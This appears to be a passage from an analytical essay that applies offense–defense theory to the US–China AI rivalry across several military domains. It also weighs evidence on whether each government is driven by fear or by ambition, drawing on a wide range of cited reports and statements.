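The balance can also change without new inventions. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, use simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. In each, further investment by both sides favours offence when spending is low and defence when it is high. In a ground invasion, a handful of soldiers cannot conquer anything. As both armies grow, the attacker can push through gaps in a thinly held border, until the defender has enough soldiers to leave no gaps.

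As a simplified example, suppose a program has ten flaws and both sides search for them with equal skill. Each side finds any given flaw with probability *f*, independently of the other. The attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker finds it and the defender does not, which has probability *f*(1 − *f*). The chance that the attacker has at least one way in is then 1 − [1 − *f*(1 − *f*)]¹⁰. The last column of the table shows what happens if the defender repairs only 80 per cent of the flaws it finds.

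| Share of flaws each side finds | Attacker has a way in | Attacker has a way in if defenders repair only 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% | 62% |
| 50% | 94% | 97% |
| 90% | 61% | 95% |
| 99% | 9% | 90% |

If defenders repair everything they find, the danger rises and then falls as both sides get better at searching, but it barely falls if defenders leave a fifth of what they find unrepaired. Repair could well be slow, because Lohn lists the need to keep systems reliable and greater bureaucracy among the disadvantages defenders face.

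Unequal skill at finding flaws also matters. If the attacker finds 90 per cent of the flaws and the defender 50 per cent, the attacker almost certainly has a way in, even if the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The numbers are illustrative, and the example ignores new flaws, which AI-written software might introduce quickly.

Garfinkel and Dafoe think these effects may help in understanding uses of AI that mainly scale up what people can already do, such as automated searches for software flaws. If their model is right, AI could make hacking much easier for a time and later make networks safer. But a crisis between Washington and Beijing could come during the first, more dangerous period, and neither government can tell from the model how long it will last.

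### Biology

In biology, attackers and defenders do different work, so equal gains in AI may not cancel out. An attacker needs one pathogen that spreads and one release. Defenders have to notice the outbreak, identify the cause, develop a vaccine or treatment, manufacture it, and persuade enough people to take it while the disease is spreading.

Fearon counts vaccines among the problems where a computed solution can take effect almost at once. That applies more to designing a vaccine than to vaccinating a country. He argues elsewhere in the chapter that AI helps much less when success depends on many people and organisations changing what they do, and much of the defenders' work depends on such changes.

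Attacking is also harder than the bare argument suggests. Someone who learns how to make a biological agent still has to produce and deliver it in quantity, and others may detect the work. A pathogen that spreads by itself would remove much of that obstacle, but experts disagree about whether anyone can design an effective one, according to a review that Fearon quotes. Fearon worries most about the number of potential attackers. He writes that if AI put such weapons within everyone's reach, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try to use them.

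Governments have stronger reasons for restraint. A state that released a contagious disease would endanger its own population and should expect retaliation. Fearon thinks even AI would struggle to design a pathogen that harmed only one nation, because of human genetic variation and the complexity of immune systems. So AI might favour attack in biology without giving the United States or China much reason to attack the other. He expects the main danger to come from individuals, non-state groups and laboratory accidents, which gives the two governments a common interest in controlling access.

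### Nuclear and conventional forces

A nuclear-armed state deters attack if enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to destroy the attacker's cities. Jervis treats this as equivalent to a defensive advantage, even though nobody can reliably defend against those weapons, because security is relatively cheap, both sides can have it at once, and neither gains by striking first in a crisis. This depends on the attacker being unable to find the weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes the fear that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create a missile defence that lets nothing through.

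Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could give a leader a reliable estimate of a first strike's chance of success. To succeed, the strike would have to destroy submarines, road-mobile missiles, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, independently of the others, it would have only about a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. Real failures would not be independent, and a single software fault could spare dozens of weapons.

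The target would also respond. Fearon lists many options:

- It could deploy decoys, so that the attacker has far more objects to track.
- If the oceans became transparent, it could keep its missile submarines in large inland lakes, such as Lake Superior or China's Lake Qinghai.
- It could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks much more rigorously. A cyberattack that did disable them would probably have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons.
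- It could defeat missile defences with manoeuvring missiles, or avoid them by smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's country.

This is a strong argument against a confident first strike, but it gives less reason to think the two sides would reach a new balance safely. Hiding nuclear devices in a rival's cities might restore deterrence, but the rival would find this at least as alarming as the AI that prompted it. Fearon accepts that AI could weaken deterrence given how forces are deployed today, and that efforts to restore it could be costly and dangerous. Countermeasures also take time to build, and AI may improve faster than a navy can change its submarines.

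He expects the greatest nuclear danger to come from a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a government losing ground might hand launch decisions to a machine and cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

Fearon guesses that AI will favour defence in conventional war once both sides have it. Better sensors and targeting make every moving force easier to hit, which hurts attackers more because they have to cross open ground. AI-assisted hacking might also make commanders doubt that any complicated operation will work. But a one-sided lead could favour attack. If China could disable American communications and missiles in the western Pacific while protecting its own, it could attack Taiwan more easily, at least for a time. An overall judgement that AI favours defence would be of little use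 to a government facing that situation.

### A lead too large to answer

A decisive strategic advantage is a separate problem, because a large enough lead could overwhelm a defender even where defence is normally easier. This worry depends heavily on how fast technology advances. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming humans on most tasks.

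Suppose one country reaches that point six months before the other, and its progress immediately becomes ten times faster. By the time its rival arrives, the leader has made progress that would have taken 60 months at the old pace. Without the acceleration, its lead would still be six months. A government that expects such an acceleration has a strong incentive to reach it first, and may feel unable to wait for clear evidence of what its rival intends. It would behave as states do in the doubly dangerous world, even if its submarines and armies were perfectly secure.

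Theft could shrink the lead. If the rival stole the accelerated system after one month, the gap would be ten months of progress at the old pace instead of 60. The theft would help less if the rival lacked the chips to run the system at scale, so espionage and computing power have to be considered together.

Catching up by honest means may also be quick. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expect no substantial gap between the major powers' breakthroughs, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They also expect breakthroughs to remain visible because companies profit from publicity. That assumption seems less safe for a system that a company keeps for its own research.

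A lead in ideas also takes time to become military power. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, trained crews and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with each other. If a weapon takes three years to field, 60 months' worth of design progress may change little in the first six months.

Nuclear weapons are again the hardest obstacle to conquest. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make an American invasion extremely risky. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. His one exception is AI that could control people's minds, and he says that in that case nuclear weapons might not even be among the five most urgent problems.

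Fearon's argument implies that conquest of the United States or China is unlikely. But the country that leads in AI might still be able to damage or coerce the other in smaller ways, and a government may fear that enough to race.

### Preventive attack

A government that expects to fall hopelessly behind may consider attacking before its rival's lead becomes decisive. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, says the AI race will cause a war only if leaders have a motive to use force and decide that using it is a good idea despite the risks. He thinks debate about AI concentrates on the motive and neglects the decision. An attacker could target data centres, chip factories, power supplies and researchers, using anything from missiles to covert sabotage. A state that already had AGI might also attack to keep its advantage.

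An attacker would face several obstacles. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which criticises proposals to deter an AI breakthrough by threatening sabotage, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. If a country concentrated its most advanced work in one guarded project, an attacker would have fewer targets to hit.

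China may also have little to gain from an attack. Mueller suggests that its leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy the results and use them more effectively. In that case, an attack would damage the research they hoped to copy. He is more concerned about limited actions that look low-risk and deniable, because these are harder to deter than a major war and could grow into one.

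*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that shape the risk of preventive war and applies them to AGI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, summarises its answer as that the race makes war more likely, provided that people believe in powerful AI. Burdette also wrote *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* with Mueller and two other colleagues. This work treats preventive attack as a risk that grows with leaders' expectations, not as the likely outcome of a race.

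### Telling attack from defence

Jervis expects three benefits when states can distinguish offensive forces from defensive ones: peaceful states can recognise each other, they get warning of aggression, and they can agree to ban the weapons most useful for attack. Delegates to the disarmament talks between the world wars argued about whether the distinction was possible. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that it depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, answered that many cases were clearly on one side or the other, even if the line was blurred. Fortifications, for example, are clearly defensive because they cannot occupy a neighbour's land.

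AI has few such clear cases. The same chips, data centres and models can design medicines, manage deliveries, find software flaws or select military targets. A data centre can switch between these tasks without changing the building. Vaynman and Volpe contrast this with nuclear technology, which is relatively isolated and has its own facilities. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about the host country's other forces. A close inspection of an AI system might expose both military and commercial secrets, which makes it much harder for a peaceful state to prove its intentions.

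AI capability is also hard to measure. Satellites can photograph aircraft and missiles, but the number of chips in a country shows only how much computing it could do, not what its models can achieve. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that two governments may reach different conclusions about how AI has changed the balance of power. Secret cyberattacks make this worse, because a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already compromised its systems, and both sides could then expect to win.

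A few measures are easier to recognise as defensive. Mueller observes that most steps to protect an AI industry, such as spare capacity and stronger data-centre security, add little to a country's ability to attack. Even these may not reassure everyone, because a government whose AI programme was safe from sabotage could feel freer to threaten others. Jervis recalls a similar case from 1936, when the German foreign minister expected fortifications in the west to give Germany more freedom to act in central Europe, because France would no longer be able to enter German territory.

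Politics adds to the uncertainty that the technology creates. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, argues that foreign governments judge a technology partly by the country that has it. In Kot's account, a civilian technology looks more likely to end up in a weapon the more private firms answer to the state and the more closely civilian and military industries work together.

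From the 1990s, the United States approved exports of dual-use goods to China for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen China's military. That policy only works if officials can tell who will use a product and for what. According to Kot, Xi Jinping's efforts to integrate different parts of Chinese society for national security made this harder, and Washington moved from restricting particular users towards limiting the whole country's access to advanced technology. When it restricted chip exports in October 2022, the Commerce Department pointed out that the Chinese military had used supercomputers to help design nuclear and hypersonic weapons.

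Kot traces this process over several decades, which helps to show that the ambiguity came before the widest restrictions. But it is a single case, as Kot acknowledges, and Washington may instead have become more afraid of China for other reasons and then interpreted every civilian link to the military as a threat. Kot leaves that problem for further research. If fear came first, clearer boundaries between Chinese companies and the military would calm Washington less than the thesis implies.

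Beijing faces a similar problem. Vaynman and Volpe note that in 2024 Anthropic deployed its Claude model in a Top Secret environment to help the US National Nuclear Security Administration evaluate risks. The stated purpose was safety, but a Chinese analyst could reasonably ask what else a commercial model might do inside the American nuclear establishment. American companies may answer to the state less directly than Chinese ones, but their technology is still hard to classify from abroad.

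### Can anyone measure the balance?

Critics object that nobody agrees on what the offence–defence balance is or how to measure it. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann reply with a definition based on cost, comparing what an attacker needs to spend to take territory with what the defender has spent on its forces. This works for tanks and fortifications but fits AI badly, because hackers do not take territory and the same model may count as spending on both attack and defence. Lohn notes that a cyber balance could mean the likelihood of attack, its cost, the damage done or the power to coerce, and doubts that a single definition would be feasible or even desirable.

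Even wars do not always show whether attack or defence has the advantage. After the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, early studies concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the advantage of defence. Later work cast doubt on this, and Jervis felt unable to reach a firm judgement. In *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, Blagden (2021) asks whether there is a meaningful balance between attack and defence that substantially affects the likelihood and severity of war.

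Defenders of offence–defence theory usually reply that leaders act on the balance they perceive. Mueller applies this to AI, arguing that beliefs about AGI will affect stability more than the pace of the technology. The events of 1914 support this view, but it also makes the theory less useful in practice, because an expert finding that AI favours defence predicts very little until leaders accept it.

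A more accurate view of whether attack or defence has the advantage does not always make war less likely. It would have done so in 1914, but Jervis thinks it would have made the 1950s more dangerous, because American and Soviet bombers and missiles were so vulnerable that each side had reason to strike first. Clark sees the same difficulty with AI, since telling policymakers how powerful it may become could also raise the risk of attack.

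The objection therefore rules out precise claims, such as a ratio for AI in general. Rough judgements about particular domains are still possible if they distinguish what the technology allows from what governments believe about it.

### Which world AI resembles

| Domain | Which side has the advantage | Can a rival tell attack from defence? | Closest world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Possibly offence for now | Rarely | Doubly dangerous |
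| Biology | Probably offence, mainly for non-state attackers | Rarely | Doubly dangerous, though states have reasons for restraint |
| Nuclear forces | Deterrence, which works like defence | Partly | Security dilemma, but both sides can be safe |
| Conventional forces | Probably defence, if both sides have AI | Rarely | Security dilemma, but both sides can be safe |
| Race for a decisive lead | Depends on the speed of progress and catch-up | Rarely | Doubly dangerous if leaders expect a sudden, lasting lead |

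The cyber judgement is the least certain, because the evidence covers attack much better than defence. It could change if software owners learn to repair flaws as fast as AI finds them. Nuclear forces are the most stable of the five. Jervis thought a world of missile submarines would be doubly stable if nobody could hunt them effectively, because a peaceful state could also signal its intentions by giving up hunting them. AI weakens that signal, because software that analyses ordinary ocean data could also search for submarines, and a rival would have trouble telling which it was doing.

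The race for a decisive lead matters most to the choice between the spiral and deterrence models. A security-seeking state can tolerate second place for a while if both governments expect rivals to catch up quickly. But if they expect a small lead to become permanent, even a security-seeking state has reason to race, so racing is very little evidence of a state's aims.

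## Judging what each government wants

A frightened government and an ambitious one may both race, so an analyst has to look for behavior that is more likely from one than the other. Expansion is no better a guide than racing. Historians still disagree, for example, about whether fear or ambition drove Germany to war in 1914.

### The dispute over Germany

The German historian Fritz Fischer reopened the question in 1961 with *Griff nach der Weltmacht* (published in English as *Germany's Aims in the First World War*). His best-known evidence is the September Programme, a list of war aims that the German chancellor's office drew up in the second month of the war. Under it, Germany would make Belgium a vassal state, take iron-ore fields from France and lead a customs union covering much of Europe. Fischer argued that German leaders had held similar ambitions before 1914 and had been willing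 to risk a major war for them.

But the general aim stated at the start of the programme is security for Germany in west and east "for all imaginable time". A government that wants that much security will look greedy to its neighbours, whatever its leaders feel. Fischer's critics also objected that aims written down after the fighting began cannot show why Germany went to war.

The rival explanation is fear of Russia, which was enlarging its army and building railways towards the German border. German generals expected that within about three years Russia would be too strong to defeat. Dale Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), argues that German leaders brought on the war because they expected their country to decline if they waited.

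Both explanations could be right, since a general who feared Russia could also want Belgium. This case fits Glaser's category of the insecure greedy state. An analyst therefore has to judge separately how afraid a government is and how much it wants beyond what its safety requires, because proof of the first does not establish the second.

### Telling fear from greed

Evidence distinguishes greed from security-seeking only if it is much more likely under one motive than the other. Suppose an analyst thinks a government is equally likely to be greedy or merely security-seeking. If a greedy government would race 95 per cent of the time and a security-seeking one 85 per cent, seeing it race raises the probability of greed from 50 to only about 53 per cent. Suppose instead that the government rejects an agreement that would keep it safe and that it could verify. If a greedy government would do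 this 80 per cent of the time and a security-seeking one 20 per cent, the probability of greed rises from 50 to 80 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but one such refusal could be stronger evidence of motive than years of chip purchases.

The clearest sign of greed is that a state pursues an aim its safety does not require, especially if doing so puts it in more danger. As the September Programme shows, governments can describe almost anything as a matter of security, so the analyst has to ask what would happen to the state if it gave up the aim.

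Restraint is evidence of what a state wants when the state gives something up by it and could have acted otherwise. Panickssery, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, considers the objection that China has had limited ambitions abroad only because it was weak. A European in 1895 might have dismissed American industrialisation because the United States had almost no army and had barely left its own continent, and soon afterwards found the Americans dismantling his empire. By the same reasoning, China's past restraint reveals very little about its aims if it was too weak to expand.

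Private records matter because leaders choose their public words for an audience. Fischer could work in German archives, but nobody outside the two governments has comparable records from Washington or Beijing today. Outside analysts can instead use budgets, anonymous remarks by officials, and statements to a domestic audience that differ from what leaders tell foreigners.

### China's plans, spending and laboratories

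In 2017, China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that this plan first alarmed American technology and defence circles. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) puts the economic targets at a $100 billion AI industry by 2030 and more than $1 trillion of additional value in other industries. Chinese leaders also want AI for military strength, but RAND finds that discussion in Beijing focuses on industrial uses and is less abstract than talk in Washington of a "race to AGI".

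Later plans keep this emphasis. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, the government pledged to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer interprets this cautious phrase to mean that the government has not committed to a particular approach. The Chinese term for AGI is also closer to "general-purpose AI", which suggests wide use more than a single breakthrough.

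Beijing has domestic reasons to care about putting AI to use. China's population is shrinking and ageing, and its leaders want robots to do the work of retiring workers, according to New York Times reporting relayed in enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*. Another reason is political. Chinese officials want AI throughout the economy in forms they can monitor and steer, according to VandeHei (2026) in *Inside China's mind on AI*.

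State-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, and in 2025 the government and state banks promised hundreds of billions more, according to the same Times reporting. American private investment reached $285 billion in 2025 alone. These figures cover different periods and kinds of money, so they cannot be compared directly, but they offer little support for the idea that China is outspending the United States.

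The way China distributes its chips is more revealing. Transformer reports no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project based on scaling would need. RAND describes a National Integrated Computing Network meant to pool resources across public and private data centres, which Beijing might one day use for a single large project. But RAND also criticises the way chips currently reach companies as inefficient, and one would hardly expect that inefficiency from a government in a hurry to build AGI.

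Some Chinese companies are much more ambitious than the national plans. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reports that DeepSeek wants to at least double the size of all its departments and become a "driving force" in developing AGI, and that Zhipu plans to spend the proceeds of a domestic share listing on its own AGI effort. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese developers trying to close the gap in self-improving AI. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", but gets the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously and don't yet take superintelligence as seriously.

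The government has not simply adopted their aims. Early in 2025, DeepSeek's founder met the premier, Li Qiang. A few days later, a vice-premier said that China would not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition, according to an Economist article relayed by Digi24's *Planul lui Xi Jinping de a învinge America la capitolul Inteligență Artificială*.

By September 2026 the official tone had become more competitive. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in state media that AI was the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. He also listed threats to Communist Party rule among AI's dangers, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). Two months earlier, Xi Jinping had told a national AI conference that AI should always remain under human control. The two statements are compatible, but anyone who read only Xi's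 would underestimate how competitive Chinese policy is.

In November, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China specialist Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than the Party's. But it suggests that the Party is starting to take seriously a technology that its national plans barely mention. A government that takes the technology seriously might become more cautious, or it might decide it has to build it first.

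### Military use and Taiwan

The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, sees a much more threatening China. In its 2026 annual report, it describes the Chinese military as seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). In the previous year's report, the commission counted roughly 350 new silos for intercontinental missiles and a 20 per cent rise in nuclear warheads within a year, and called the build-up a "war footing", according to Fox News.

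China's missile silos are poor evidence of greed. A state that fears a first strike has good reason to build more silos, and AI that could find submarines and mobile launchers would strengthen that reason. The Chinese military's interest in chips is what one would expect from any great power. The Pentagon's request for AI funding, for example, rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

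Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, describes the Chinese companies building the most advanced models as civilian, with little or no connection to the military. This may well be true of their business now, but it does not show what the state could require of them in a war.

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that penetrated American water, power and transport systems, is harder to explain as self-protection. According to Beyond the Horizon's summary of the commission's 2025 report, the campaign was meant to cause panic and paralyse American mobilisation in a conflict. If so, China was preparing to hurt civilians to keep American forces away. Taiwan is the most plausible place for such a conflict, so how to interpret the campaign depends on what Beijing wants there.

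Taiwan is the strongest evidence that China has aims beyond safety. Beijing claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan has governed itself since 1949, and the People's Republic has survived and grown much stronger without it. Chinese leaders see unification as recovering their own territory, and they may believe that the Party could not survive Taiwan's formal independence. In Glaser's terms, though, wanting the island for national reasons is a greedy aim, however sincerely the government believes in its claim. The aim is also limited and far older than modern AI, and it is weak evidence about whether China wants to dominate anyone else.

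Even an attack on Taiwan might not show what Beijing wants, because what looked like conquest could be driven by fear of an American lead. Triolo warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to reaching AGI with advanced chips made in Taiwan, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise have considered.

### American plans and presidential statements

American plans are more openly about winning. The Trump administration began its July 2025 AI Action Plan by declaring that the United States was in "a race to achieve global dominance in AI". According to *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), the plan treats AI as a contest in which the dominant country will gain overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages.

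In practice, much of that dominance means market share. The plan's main measures include removing regulatory barriers, building infrastructure faster, buying more AI for the government and spreading American technology abroad. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's. Transformer reports that his colleague Sriram Krishnan called predictions that AGI was close a harmful distraction and said events had largely disproved them. A government with advisers like these is competing hard, but not obviously racing to build superintelligence.

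Congress's advisory commission went much further in 2024. MeriTalk reported that its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the commission described the two countries as "neck and neck" across critical and emerging technologies. The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence for such a race "threadbare".

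This proposal is weak evidence about American policy. Two commissioners explain in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress created the commission to watch China and the executive branch, and that the government may ignore its recommendations. The commission's priorities have also changed. Its top recommendation in 2025 was to create a single agency for sanctions and export controls. None of the proposals described in The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* is an AGI programme, though one recommendation on advanced technology is in a classified annex. An analyst who counts the 2024 proposal as American policy should also count every bold essay by a Chinese adviser as Beijing's policy.

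Presidential statements are stronger evidence of what a government wants. In September 2026 Donald Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and promised that the United States would keep leading China and everyone else. After meeting Xi in Washington that month, he said China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead, and that a leader does not give its rivals access, according to Antena 3's *SUA și China nu vor colabora pentru dezvoltarea AI*. He also rejected calls for a slowdown and called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a myth, according to 1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI*.

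Trump's tone then became less consistent, though he still wanted the United States to stay ahead. At a rally in October he said that superintelligence, his preferred name for AI, could become "too super" and needed watching. In November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he opposed any global regulation that might control or restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. On 20 November he said that he and Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails".

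A lead over China can serve safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. But a government that wants a lead for safety should have some idea how large it needs to be. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. She concludes that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better".

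Qian attributes America's open-ended aim to anxiety, though from Beijing it would look like greed. In her account, Americans keep finding new reasons to think China is catching up, even while Chinese models trail in tests. Biden's senior officials told Axios reporters on background that every move was meant to keep China from getting there first, which fits anxiety better than greed. Their public restrictions on chips reflected the same fear, so in this case their private remarks match their public policy.

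Restraint that involves a real sacrifice is hard to find on either side. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for instance to allow conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. They take this as a sign that Washington has not raced consistently. But these sales earn money for an American company, and Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Beijing's failure to concentrate its computing power is equally ambiguous, because it has much less to concentrate.

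### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and his colleagues do not yet see the secrecy or the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they do not think that China is obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote in a 2026 book chapter that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

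The absence of AGI from China's main strategy supports this reading, as does other evidence collected by Transformer. Chinese companies spend far less than American ones on pursuing AGI. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Prominent Chinese scientists disagree about whether larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao both argue that AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing in other areas, including efficiency, adoption and physical uses such as robotics.

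The sources for this reading overlap. Rendall and his colleagues rely partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work, and one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors wrote the Transformer article, which draws on their joint paper. But RAND and Brookings reach similar conclusions about China's economic emphasis, and anyone can check the wording of the plans.

A bigger difficulty is that China may be emphasizing adoption because it lacks chips and money, not because it prefers that approach. RAND reports that shortages of computing power force Chinese companies to choose between improving their models now and becoming less vulnerable to sanctions later. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, similarly thinks it would make no sense for laboratories with fewer chips and less money to rely entirely on scale. If scarcity explains the emphasis, it could change quickly once chips become plentiful.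 Researchers at Chinese laboratories told Mint that they were still months or more behind their American counterparts, and some thought an existential threat was too distant to worry about.

By November 2026 there was no public sign of a state-led Chinese crash programme for superintelligence, although several companies wanted AGI and the Party's theorists had begun to discuss an intelligence explosion. The absence of such a sign does not show that China would choose not to build superintelligence if it became feasible, or that China lacks greedy aims, because a state can seek dominance by other means.

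### The case for a Chinese bid for dominance

The strongest version of this argument holds even without superintelligence. China could give away good models, make other countries dependent on them and gain influence as the technology spreads. A November 2026 congressional report calls this a "deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence", according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026).

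OpenRouter, an American service that directs requests to different models, found that open-weight models received 60 per cent of American token requests in August 2026 (tokens are the small units of text that models process). Most of these models were Chinese. The true share may be higher, since companies can run such models on their own machines, which OpenRouter cannot count. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through commercial interfaces.

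The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that because open models need less computing power to deploy, Chinese manufacturers can use them widely, collect data from their factories and build better industrial systems with it. Rivals would find that data hard to copy. Restrictions on training chips might then do little to stop China from gaining an advantage, since the advantage would come from factory data.

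Some Chinese writers openly recommend such a strategy. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di urges Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to persuade as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. He compares this to Mao's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside. Analysts can cite such proposals, along with the missile build-up and Volt Typhoon, to describe a state preparing to weaken American power economically and resist it militarily.

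This case is good evidence of ambition but weaker evidence of its purpose. Di is an academic giving advice, and American companies told the congressional investigators that they chose Chinese models for performance, price, speed and flexibility. Uren finds the report vague about specific security risks. Open weights are also an odd tool for coercion, because a customer who has downloaded a model can keep running it after a dispute with Beijing. Any leverage would have to come from updates, later closed models or the surrounding industry.

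The American plan has much the same commercial aim, so wanting the world to use one's AI should be judged the same way for both governments, whether as proof of greed or as ordinary competition for markets. An analyst could reasonably answer that China's political system makes dependence on China more dangerous, but that is a judgement about how a state would use its influence, and the sales figures alone cannot support it.

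### The view from Beijing

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, written for a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao (2025) finds many features of Herz's security dilemma in the AI rivalry. One is the lack of any binding international treaty on AI.

Xiao accepts that Chinese actions contributed to American suspicion. Beijing's industrial plan "Made in China 2025", its Belt and Road investments and its spending on advanced industries made American policymakers fear a challenge to their leadership. Washington then widened its definition of national security, screened foreign investment more strictly, controlled exports and blacklisted Chinese firms. Xiao writes that Beijing sees these measures as an attempt to contain China's AI, preserve American hegemony and deny China its legitimate right to technological progress.

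American writing gives Chinese officials further grounds for this interpretation. In a 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use superior AI to give authoritarian countries a choice between becoming democratic and sharing the benefits, or facing a stronger military. He does not speak for the US government, but a Party official who reads the essay has a good reason to fear losing power, even if American forces never approach China. Chen Yixin's list of dangers combines threats to the Party with threats to the country, although the two are different.

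Xiao describes the fear well but does not test whether fear is the only motive. A greedy Chinese government would also object to containment and want foreigners to see the rivalry as a mutual misunderstanding. The same caution applies to American officials who say they only want to protect themselves. Even so, Xiao's account fits how each side interprets the other. Trump interprets Chinese proposals as an attempt to stop American progress, and Beijing interprets American restrictions as an attempt to stop China's. Each attributes the other's conduct to hostility more readily than to fear, as Jervis would expect.

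### Motives that neither model covers

Much of the race is between companies. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) distinguishes a race among around five companies from the one between the superpowers. OpenAI and Anthropic would compete for customers even if China did not exist, and Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* that superintelligence is a Silicon Valley pursuit. Commercial competition may explain the speed of American development better than Washington's plans do. The governments still bear some responsibility, because they could slow their companies down and have mostly chosen not to.

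Prestige is another motive. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites Barnhart's work on how prestige drove the American and Soviet space race, with possible parallels for AI. A government that races for prestige gains little from a promise that nobody will attack it, but a visible achievement of its own might satisfy it. Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, places Chinese AI in a long tradition of treating science as a means of development and state-building. A government with that tradition would invest heavily in AI even without an American rival.

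Domestic lobbying can also produce a policy that reflects neither a country's fears nor its ambitions. Rendall and his colleagues compare the American technology industry to earlier groups that had privileged information, profited from competitive policies and exaggerated foreign threats. American policy has shifted so much partly because some companies want to deny China chips while others want to sell them, and their relative influence has changed from one president to the next. Similar pressures surely exist in China, where local governments set up their own AI laboratories and pilot zones, but outsiders see much less of those pressures.

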